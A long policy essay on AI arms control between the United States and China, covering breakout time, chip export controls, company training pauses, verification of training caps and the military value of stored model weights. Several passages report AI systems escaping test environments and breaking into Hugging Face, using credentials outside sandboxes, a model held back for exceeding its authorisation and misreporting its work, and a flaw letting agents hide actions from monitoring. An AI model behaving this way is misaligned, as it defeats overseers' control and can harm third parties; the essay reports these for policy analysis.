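The draft is meant to keep departing states from taking a reserve with them. A government that gives its twelve months' notice must use that time to show that it won't be able to build dangerous systems afterwards, which would presumably mean giving up its large clusters and chip factories. Finke's four-month clause is meant to do the opposite, by letting a signatory leave in time to train something stronger. Scher and colleagues also worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry that the agreement permits, and then leave, so both the United States and China would have to approve any transfer of chip-making equipment between parties.

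Another option would be to make chips that run only with a digital licence, which could expire every few weeks and require signatures from several states. If a government seized a data centre, the chips would stop working when the licence ran out. The government would lose the use of its ready stock of old models as well as the means of breakout, because both depend on the same chips. But a rival could also shut down part of a country's economy by refusing to sign, and a state that expected war might do that as its first move.

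Nobody has yet built locks strong enough for this purpose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that suitable mechanisms are two to five years away, and hope that owners could then fit them to existing chips within another year or two. But the estimate concerns a state that tampers in secret and faces serious consequences if caught. A state already at war would have less to fear from discovery and could openly put its best engineers to work on the chips. The locks would then delay it only until those engineers defeated them.

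Data centres and chip factories could also be built in third countries, where neither rival could easily take them over. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan, by contrast, would have put nuclear plants inside the rival powers. Foreign sites would lengthen breakout for both rivals at once, and each might accept that if it trusted the host. But the host would need to resist pressure from both and might become a target for either. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, already faces this risk. China claims the island, and the most widely feared war between the two powers would be fought there.

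### Whether states would accept such terms, and who could enforce them

The nuclear powers accepted limits that let them keep warheads in storage, but the record is less encouraging for limits designed to leave nothing. In Schelling's account, a responsible government would hide a little plutonium, and such a government today might hide a copy of the best model. Ford suspects that rivals would agree to rely on rebuilding their weapons only after their relations had improved so much that they no longer needed to. Mazarr disagreed, arguing that states' views of one another would not have to change much from what they were just after the Cold War. If Ford is right that a scheme that keeps a reserve needs this much trust, one that removes it would need even more.

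Fear of the technology itself could replace some of that trust. A government convinced that a more advanced system would escape its control would gain nothing by winning the race Schelling described. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate an agreement. But a limit with a wide safety margin also rules out many systems that are not dangerous in this way. If the limit is set three years of progress short of danger, the first year of progress beyond it might improve planning, intelligence analysis or cyberattack with little risk of losing control. Generals would want those models most, and a state could begin a breakout intending to stop there.

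Enforcement against a great power would be harder still. Ford reports that the RAND study treated the use of conventional force by other countries to disable a new nuclear arsenal as conceivable against a state like North Korea, but very hard to imagine against China or Russia. The MIRI draft has the same gap. It includes plans for a mechanism that would let its Executive Council switch off chips remotely if the council cannot verify compliance. At first, however, the council's only members would be the United States and China, and it would act by consensus, so if either country broke the agreement, the council apparently could not switch off that country's chips without its consent.

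The other power would then have to act alone. Enforcement under the draft is expected to begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and countries may escalate to other ways of disrupting a forbidden project. Between states already at war, sanctions would add little pressure, and a strike on a data centre would look like any other act of war. Even a treaty that explicitly applied in all circumstances would need someone able to enforce it.

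The terms differ in how much they depend on enforcement after the fighting starts. Notice periods, inspections and council decisions need cooperation that a war would probably end. Locks and foreign sites could restrict access until engineers broke the locks or troops reached the sites. If nobody had kept the weights or built the chips, a great power would need time to replace them even if it no longer respected the agreement. But a government that feared war would find terms that required this the hardest to accept, because it would have to give up its best models without being sure that its rival had done the same. If the rival had kept a copy, the government that complied would enter the war with the weaker AI.

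## The view that limits weaken only those who keep them, and how well limits hold

Proponents of the first two views assume that both rivals would keep the limit until war was close. Those who hold the third view expect one rival to cheat from the start, so the other would enter a war with a stagnant industry as well as old models.

### AI as an industrial base

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons. Arms control works by counting and capping objects, whereas AI depends on an industrial base of chips, factories, electricity and engineers.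 The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. A limit meant to restrain armies would therefore also hold back the civilian industry that a country relies on in a long war.

Dodge and Hochberg also expect American courts and regulators to make American companies obey a treaty, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure Chinese companies do not. They think Beijing favours AI arms control for this reason, and because China is behind in models and chips and would gain from slowing everyone else. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of Cold War treaties, and add that a cheater learns more about the regulated weapons than a state that complies.

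Some of their evidence about China concerns espionage rather than treaties. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign. The group attacked about 30 targets and broke into roughly four. This shows that China is willing to turn American models against American interests, but it is weak evidence of how China would treat a limit it had signed because it feared losing control of AI. They also give little evidence for the claim that nobody can inspect AI. The passage that makes the claim cites no test of any inspection method, and according to a closing note, Claude 4.7 largely wrote that part of the article and the authors edited it.

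Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on some inspection. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools, rented computing and expertise, and they report estimates that these chokepoints could last five to ten years. They also want controls on chips already sold. A government can't enforce those controls without knowing where the chips are, which treaty inspectors would also need to know.

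*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different picture of China. Charles Ferguson, who invests in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, thinks American export controls have long failed and China's AI industry is approaching parity. He objects that every state would have to comply with a limit, but states can hide or falsify software and training data. He also warns that inspections would give each power a chance to spy on the other's best systems. The disagreement about China's position matters because a state can withstand some cheating by a rival without falling behind only if it has a long lead.

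### Why no binding limit has emerged

These critics mostly predict what would happen after governments signed an agreement. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British international affairs institute Chatham House, explains why governments have not signed one. It describes binding coordination on many aspects of AI as "close to impossible" at present. The United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and it currently prefers to shield them from regulation altogether. China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Private companies control much of the computing power, and international bodies lack the means to enforce anything against them. Smaller countries fear losing access to the technology and have little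 interest in strict rules.

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could break this deadlock. The Chernobyl disaster, for example, led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules for banks. They recommend drafting treaties in advance so that governments can adopt them quickly.

Four months after their paper appeared, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident alarmed people in the industry, and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

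Governments have done less. Lonergan (2026) writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue Washington and Beijing announced in September does not restrain development. She notes that it includes no verification or enforcement and compares it to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps to reduce misunderstandings. In November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

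When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Those guardrails can hardly include a ceiling on training, because Trump told the wider summit there that he opposed any global regulation that would control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Disputes over chips remain open, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expects the two to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

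This record supports Wilkinson and colleagues more than it supports Dodge and Hochberg. It shows that the United States currently refuses a limit, so nobody has been able to test whether China would cheat on one.

### Chip export controls

American controls on chip exports partly substitute for that test. China never agreed to them and has strong reasons to evade them, so they show how well a hardware limit holds against a determined buyer.

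In October 2023 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were for a company headquartered in China. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, but because the rule did not expressly mention renting, they could apparently rent time on them in foreign data centres. Demand fell in China and rose nearby, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

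The Biden administration published a broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, two days before it was due to take effect, and left the rental route open for another 18 months. BIS (2026) then announced a rule to close that route. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

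Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the site will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,840, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, almost 50 times the MIRI draft's registration threshold. If each H100 performed 990 trillion operations per second, the figure used in the draft, 750 of them would reach the draft's training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days, or in about a month at half that speed. The rule would therefore obstruct the largest training runs but allow some that the draft would ban.

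The rule may also be hard to defend in court. BIS now says its 2023 rule already banned such rentals. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

Some buyers broke the rules. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled the server makers Dell and Supermicro about where machines with restricted Nvidia chips were going. Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg cite both cases as proof that enforcement is lax. The cases show the routes buyers used but not how many chips were involved, so they cannot show what share of China's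 computing power escaped the controls.

The effect on China's total capacity is also disputed. Dodge and Hochberg still consider the country behind in hardware, while Ferguson says it has a self-sustaining technology industry. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says Chinese efforts to replace each step of the foreign supply chain are slow because modern chips are so complex.

The shift to renting is clearer, and it matters for war because the chips stay abroad. A data centre in Malaysia can train a model for a Chinese company in peacetime, and the company can take the weights home, but the host government or the American supplier might cut off access to the chips in a crisis. The controls may thus have reduced China's wartime reserve of chips more than they slowed its peacetime progress in models. But they also gave China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which no foreign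 government could shut down.

### The pauses and suspensions of 2026

AI companies have also limited themselves, and their pauses show how long a limit lasts when the company keeping it can end it without anyone else's agreement.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped some uses of its frontier models in its research clusters. It later wrote that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and smaller-scale training continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold while the company validated its safeguards and looked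 for more evidence that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company said at the time that it expected to need further pauses, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from its research environments, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

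OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A foreign government that relied on the company's public statements would have learned of it three weeks late.

Anthropic's limits have also changed with competition. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It still paused some riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, as it reported that August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay of at least six weeks, which moved the pre-training of Anthropic's next model from November to January. Anthropic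 would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security. It also imposed a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help to build its successors, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

Smaller internal research continues and will make up some of the time lost to the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving models to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following, though they could presumably move back.

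Earlier in the year, the US government imposed a different kind of limit, which restricted who could use a model but left the weights with its developer. To comply with export controls, Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, entirely for several weeks. The administration then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Nolan describes a policy with few rules and little transparency.

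Every developer that paused kept its ability to resume. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, but even then it kept the model. This supports the fear of a quick breakout, since restarting took a decision and some security repairs but no rebuilding. It is much weaker evidence that a pause ruins the company that pauses. A six-week delay would use up about a fifth of the seven-month American lead over China that Finke assumes, even if China did not slow down. American competitors may be much closer, which makes it harder for any one company to pause first.

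Amodei wants federal law to solve this problem, because he thinks voluntary measures will never bind everyone. A law could treat all American developers alike, but it would not bind Chinese ones, so Dodge and Hochberg's objection would remain.

### Checking a cap on training

Whether a treaty could answer that objection depends on how well each side could see what the other was training. Inspectors would start with the chips. A small number of plants, nearly all belonging to the Taiwanese company TSMC, make most advanced AI processors, and three companies dominate the special memory they need. Inspectors could therefore compile a first register from production and sales records and check it against what they found in declared data centres. Chips missing from the register would wear out and become obsolete, and a supervised industry would not replace them.

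Electricity use offers another check. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, which a grid operator would be unlikely to miss. In November Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power readings can help expose a large undeclared site, but they can't reliably show whether a declared site is training a new model or running an old one. Inspectors would need to examine the work the chips are doing to find that out.

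The MIRI draft adds checks on people. Inspectors could interview researchers and place auditors inside selected organisations. Employees who reported a violation would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum. A party with a credible suspicion about a site could demand an inspection within 24 hours. These measures would help most against secret research, which needs far fewer chips than a large training run.

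The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) also examines whether a state could spread a forbidden training run over many small, unregistered sites. It reports that the original definition of a registrable cluster left a gap, which the team has closed by also counting a cluster's memory. The change nearly doubles the cost of such a project. With the draft's other checks, the study finds it highly unlikely that a cheater could keep the project secret.

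This study is the most specific evidence against the claim that verification is impossible, but it comes from the organisation that wrote the treaty. It also relies on a simulation that extends published results to larger scales than anyone has tried.

Inspectors' access remains the hardest problem. Inspectors learn little about a model from registers and power meters, but they could learn how to build a better one by examining code and data. The MIRI draft requires access to code and data for the larger permitted runs, which is close to what Wilkinson and colleagues say China cannot accept. Ferguson's warning about espionage applies to both countries.

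A pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems shows why inspectors would want that access anyway. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI later told them that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The two organisations had OpenAI's cooperation, and inspectors from a rival state would probably get less.

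A limit on capability would be even harder to check than a limit on training compute. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. One measure he suggested is how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text in a test set. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that developers use different data, so their scores are not directly comparable, and that post-training can make a model more capable without changing a score taken after pre-training. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. Training compute is a cruder guide to danger, but inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran.

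### What a leaky limit costs

The main reply to the critics is that a limit can be worth keeping even if it doesn't hold perfectly. If both sides stop, neither loses its position relative to the other. If one side cheats but has to work slowly and in secret, it gains ground more slowly than it would by working openly while its rival had stopped.

Suppose that State A is seven months ahead of State B, as Finke assumes the United States is of China. A stops completely. B goes on in secret at some fraction of its former speed. A's lead then shrinks as follows:

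A's remaining lead = 7 months − B's speed × months since the limit began

| B's speed while cheating | A's lead after 12 months | Time until B draws level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | Never |
| 10% | 5.8 months | 70 months |
| 25% | 4 months | 28 months |
| 50% | 1 month | 14 months |
| 100% | B is 5 months ahead | 7 months |

The last row is the critics' case, in which A limits itself and B does not slow down. The MIRI team concedes that a halt by the leading country alone would most likely not be enough, because the country in second place would catch up and carry on. The rows above it show what verification has to achieve. If inspection can hold a cheater to a quarter of its normal speed, A has 28 months to discover the violation before it loses its lead.

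Nobody knows which row is realistic. The first looks optimistic, because buyers found ways around export controls even when chips were hard to get. The narrow supply chain and the MIRI findings on covert training count against the last row, if China and the main chip-making countries are all inside the agreement. B might also catch up faster than its own research would allow by training on the answers of A's existing models, as Dodge and Hochberg believe DeepSeek did with Western models. That would help B match A more than overtake it.

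A country's position in AI is also only part of its relative power. Ferguson writes that Chinese manufacturers will probably make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, whereas the US Defense Department has aimed to have 300,000 by 2027. A perfect mutual freeze would preserve America's lead in models while China kept building drones and other weapons that the freeze did not cover. An American general might reasonably see that as a loss, while a Chinese general might object that the freeze made his country's disadvantage in AI permanent.

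If Finke's estimate of the gap is right, China would also need stricter inspections than the United States would. The United States could tolerate some Chinese cheating while its lead lasted, but China would fall further behind with every month of American cheating. China would find it hard to get such inspections of American laboratories without opening its own in return.

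## Whether stored models keep their military value

If both rivals keep a freeze until war comes, their armies could use the old models sooner than any other part of the reserve. A government can wait if it trusts those models, but it has a reason to leave the limit early if it expects them to become useless after a few years.

### What storing a model involves

The owner of a model can make exact copies of the file that holds its weights. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Drives fail, so the owner would keep several copies in different places and move them to new drives every few years. To check a copy, the owner computes a hash, a short code derived from the entire file, and compares it with the one recorded at storage. If damage or sabotage has altered even one weight, the hashes will almost certainly differ.

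Theft is harder to notice than loss because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Encryption makes a stolen copy useless without the key, but the owner must also keep the key safe for years. Keeping more copies reduces the risk of loss but increases the risk of theft.

Running the model again also requires software that spreads the weights over many chips and turns text into numbers the model can process. Engineers write this software for particular chips, and it may need changes to run on newer ones. An owner can store the old machines along with the weights or employ a few people who know how to adapt the software. The owner needs enough chips for inference too, and in a crisis those may be in use for other work.

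At least one leading developer already stores its old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of every model it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave reasons unrelated to war, including users' attachment to particular models, research on older models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Anthropic called storing the weights a small and low-cost step. Serving models to the public is expensive by comparison, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models offered.

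Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first of its models to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic usually shuts retired models down completely, but made an exception for Opus 3 and has not committed to doing the same for later models. Most retired models will therefore be files that nobody is running, and their owner would have to set them up again before an army could use them.

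In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company does, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. This could matter in a long freeze, since under the MIRI draft nobody could lawfully train replacements for many of the lost models.

### How an intact model loses value

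A model's training data stops at a fixed date. In the case of the two rivals, war threatens three years after signing, and the data doesn't cover the equipment, software and commanders that have appeared since. This is probably the easiest loss to repair. Users can supply current documents with their questions, though somebody has to collect the documents and keep them up to date, and the MIRI draft allows some further training of old models.

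In cyber operations, a stored model can also lose value because defenders repair flaws in their software. A list of flaws that a model found in 2026 might be nearly worthless by 2029. The model could still look for new ones, but there might be fewer that it could find. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says his team has used successive Claude models to harden the Firefox browser, and each round has left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". Yet by Mozilla's measures, Claude Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as much as its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Repairs guided by one model evidently left flaws that a stronger one could find.

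Under a mutual freeze, neither side would develop a stronger model. Each could run its frozen models over its own code repeatedly until they found few new flaws. Those models would then become less useful for attack, even though neither side had fallen behind.

New software brings new flaws that a stored model could exploit. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that the number of flaws publicly listed each year grew from about 6,500 to more than 48,000 in a decade, and he expects AI-written code to add more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, noted in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), that disclosures spiked after Anthropic introduced Mythos. Attackers can also use a disclosed flaw until the system's owner installs the repair, which some owners take years to do.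 A stored model would probably be least useful against targets that had used similar models to protect themselves.

Before an army can get much from a model, somebody also has to link it to military networks and data, test it on the intended jobs, and teach people to recognise when its answers are wrong. A cap on model training forbids none of this. During a two-year freeze, an army could do this work with a model that stays the same, whereas without a freeze it might have to repeat some of the tests for each new version. An old model could therefore gain military value during a freeze, but not if it sits unused on an encrypted drive.

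### A worked example with the Epoch Capabilities Index

A rival's better model can make an old one less valuable even if the old one works as well as ever. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a rough measure of this. It combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number. Only the differences between ECI scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

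According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without this ability had advanced by 6 points a year. A trend line that starts in April 2024 gives about 15 points a year, so a range of 14 to 15 is reasonable. For a state that stops training while its rival goes on:

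growth in the gap = 14 to 15 points × rival's speed × years in storage

The rival's speed is 1 if it continues at its normal pace and 0 if it also stops. After two years, a stored model is 28 to 30 points further behind a rival that never slowed down. If the rival cheats by continuing at a quarter of its normal pace, the gap grows by about 7 points. Under a mutual freeze the gap stays the same, so a country that was seven months behind at signing, as Finke assumes China is, would remain about 8 points behind.

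Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had the highest score in the data Epoch AI used, which ran to 1 September 2026.

| Older model | Newer model | Time between releases | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-5.5 (158.7) | 8½ months | 8.7 |
| o3-pro (147.5) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 12 months | 15.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 24 months | 32.5 |
| GPT-4 of March 2023 (126.2) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 39 months | 36.3 |

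The 24-month gap is larger than the formula predicts because it includes a jump of nearly five points when reasoning models arrived. A state that stored its best model in June 2024 and faced an unrestrained rival in June 2026 would have been in roughly the position of someone using Claude 3.5 Sonnet against an opponent using Fable 5.

Epoch AI also noted that, when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. If that relation still held, 28 to 30 points would mean tasks about 50 to 60 times as long. But nobody has shown that it will hold at higher scores, and small differences in the index may be noise, since the 90 per cent interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

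The index gives little direct evidence of a model's military value. It is meant to measure a broad ability that helps with many tasks, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field. A model trained to pick out vehicles in satellite pictures could be worth more to an army than a better chatbot. Developers can also inflate scores by tuning their models to particular benchmarks. No benchmark score shows whether a model will stay reliable when an enemy feeds it false information, or whether officers will trust it.

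Scores also leave out the cost of running a model, which would matter a great deal when chips were scarce. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6 Astra had come out only that September. Part of the saving is a price cut, but the newer model also does demanding tasks with less output. A state with an old model might therefore need several times as many chips as its rival to do the same work.

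### Capability that developers hold back

Public products can also give a misleading picture of the reserve, because developers restrict what customers may do with their strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products, released on 9 November, are the same underlying model. Anyone may use Fable, but organisations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for access.

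The two differ in their safeguards, which include classifiers (programs that look for dangerous requests). Fable's classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. Help Net Security reports that an older model answers these requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, were also one model with different safeguards.

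A developer can lift such a restriction by no longer sending requests through the classifiers. The weights stay the same, so there is no training run for a treaty to cap or an inspector to notice. The change would probably take hours or days, mostly spent deciding who should have access. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and those refusals are built into the weights. Removing them takes further training, but far less than making the model did, and probably less than the 10^23 FLOP that the MIRI draft allows for old models.

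OpenAI restricts its models in a similar way. It rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. It gave the model first to selected cybersecurity customers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have the same rating, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and OpenAI released both with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. GPT-6 Cyber is available only to approved security customers. It found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

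GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case. OpenAI held the model back in late September because, it said, the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A developer can withhold a model from customers without deleting it, so a shelved model can remain in the reserve. An army could run one without further training, but it would get the fault along with the capability. A model that exceeds its instructions could do much more harm in a military network during a crisis than in an office.

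A freeze would preserve faults of this kind in older models too. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. A freeze that began in June would have left Anthropic with Mythos 5. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested.

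### What a stored model could do in a cyberattack

Cybersecurity tests offer the clearest public evidence of how useful a current model might be in a later war. One of Anthropic's tests covers 1,829 previously published flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of them, compared with 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. These results suggest that a state with a model's weights and enough chips could search large amounts of software for weaknesses with few experts.

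The figures also come from a company that sells the model. Rediscovering a published flaw may be easier than finding an unknown one, particularly if the training data included a description of it. Britain's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, so the British government has some knowledge of such models that doesn't depend on the developer's word.

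Epoch AI made a broader outside comparison by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Most of them measure how well a model turns a known weakness into a working attack. On that index, Mythos Preview, the first model in the Mythos line, was about seven months ahead of the trend. A model can therefore be more advanced in a skill that armies want than its general score implies, and a state that stored such a model just before a freeze would keep that advantage.

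But a useful military operation requires more than a successful benchmark attack. An army would also have to get access to the right network, know what the target does, and time the attack to support its other forces. Tests of individual skills cover little of this. The results are better evidence that a stored model would save expert labour than that it would decide a battle.

### Why deletion is hard to prove

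Governments could try to shrink the reserve by having developers destroy their strongest weights, as the September proposal on breakout time recommends. Using a trusted hash from an earlier inspection, inspectors could confirm that a file was the model in question, then watch the developer erase it and shred the drives. They still could not rule out other copies this way.

Nuclear inspectors can compare the plutonium a country has produced with the plutonium it declares, since every warhead uses some up. Copying model weights uses up no material, so inspectors can't detect hidden copies this way. Records of file transfers would help, but the developer keeps them. Searching other people's computers for a file with a matching hash would also work poorly, because changing one of a trillion numbers changes the hash but leaves the model practically the same.

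Even an honest developer could lose track of a copy, since a widely used model runs in many data centres and each may make backups. If inspectors had a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, their chance of finding all n copies would be 0.99^n, which is about 82 per cent for 20 copies and 37 per cent for 100. A government that hid a copy would lower these odds considerably. It would get little use from the copy in peacetime, because running it on a large scale could reveal it, but detection would matter much less once war began.

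Some of a model's ability can also survive in other models that developers trained on its answers, and destroying the original weights would not affect those models.

### The level set by published weights

Deletion would not eliminate open-weight models, which anyone can download. Even if states deleted every more capable model under a treaty, each would still have the best published ones in reserve.

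Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been on average four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. The four-month and 8-point figures do not match neatly, because at 14 points a year an 8-point gap would take almost seven months to cross, which is closer to the six to eight months in the September proposal. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open models tune them more heavily for benchmarks, so the true gap may be wider.

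Open-weight models trail closed models by more in cybersecurity than on the general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Deleting stored models would therefore remove more of the reserve's cybersecurity capability than the general index suggests.

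The floor also limits what a state risks by deleting its best models. If its rival secretly kept a copy, the honest state could still use published models about 8 points below the frontier. That disadvantage is real, but much smaller than the 28 to 30 points it would lose by stopping for two years while the rival went on training. The same floor limits how much deletion can improve safety. And because every other country could download the same models, the two leading powers would give up most of their present advantage over everyone else, apart from having more chips to run them.

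## How quickly computing power could be turned to war

How soon an army could get the chips to run its stored models or train better ones depends on what happened to the hardware under the limit. The chips might still be running under monitoring, they might have been locked or scattered, or they might have been scrapped along with the factories that make them.

### From monitored chips to scrapped factories

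Either rival's army could take over part of a running data centre within days by removing civilian users. Training would take longer to restart if inspectors had made the owners fit slow cables. Epoch AI, which tracks data-centre construction through satellite images and permits, assumes that a data centre normally starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to install the interior, racks and network. Replacing cables alone should take much less time, perhaps a few weeks if the owner has kept the fast ones in a warehouse.

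Nobody knows how long the locks described earlier would hold, but the effect of scattering chips is easier to estimate. If a treaty split a cluster of 100,000 chips into lots of 16, the largest that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, the government would have to collect them from 6,250 places and find somewhere to install them. If it had no suitable building, it would need at least four months to build one, which is how long the fastest build so far took. Finke, citing Epoch AI, gives 12 months as the fastest planned build for a one-gigawatt site.

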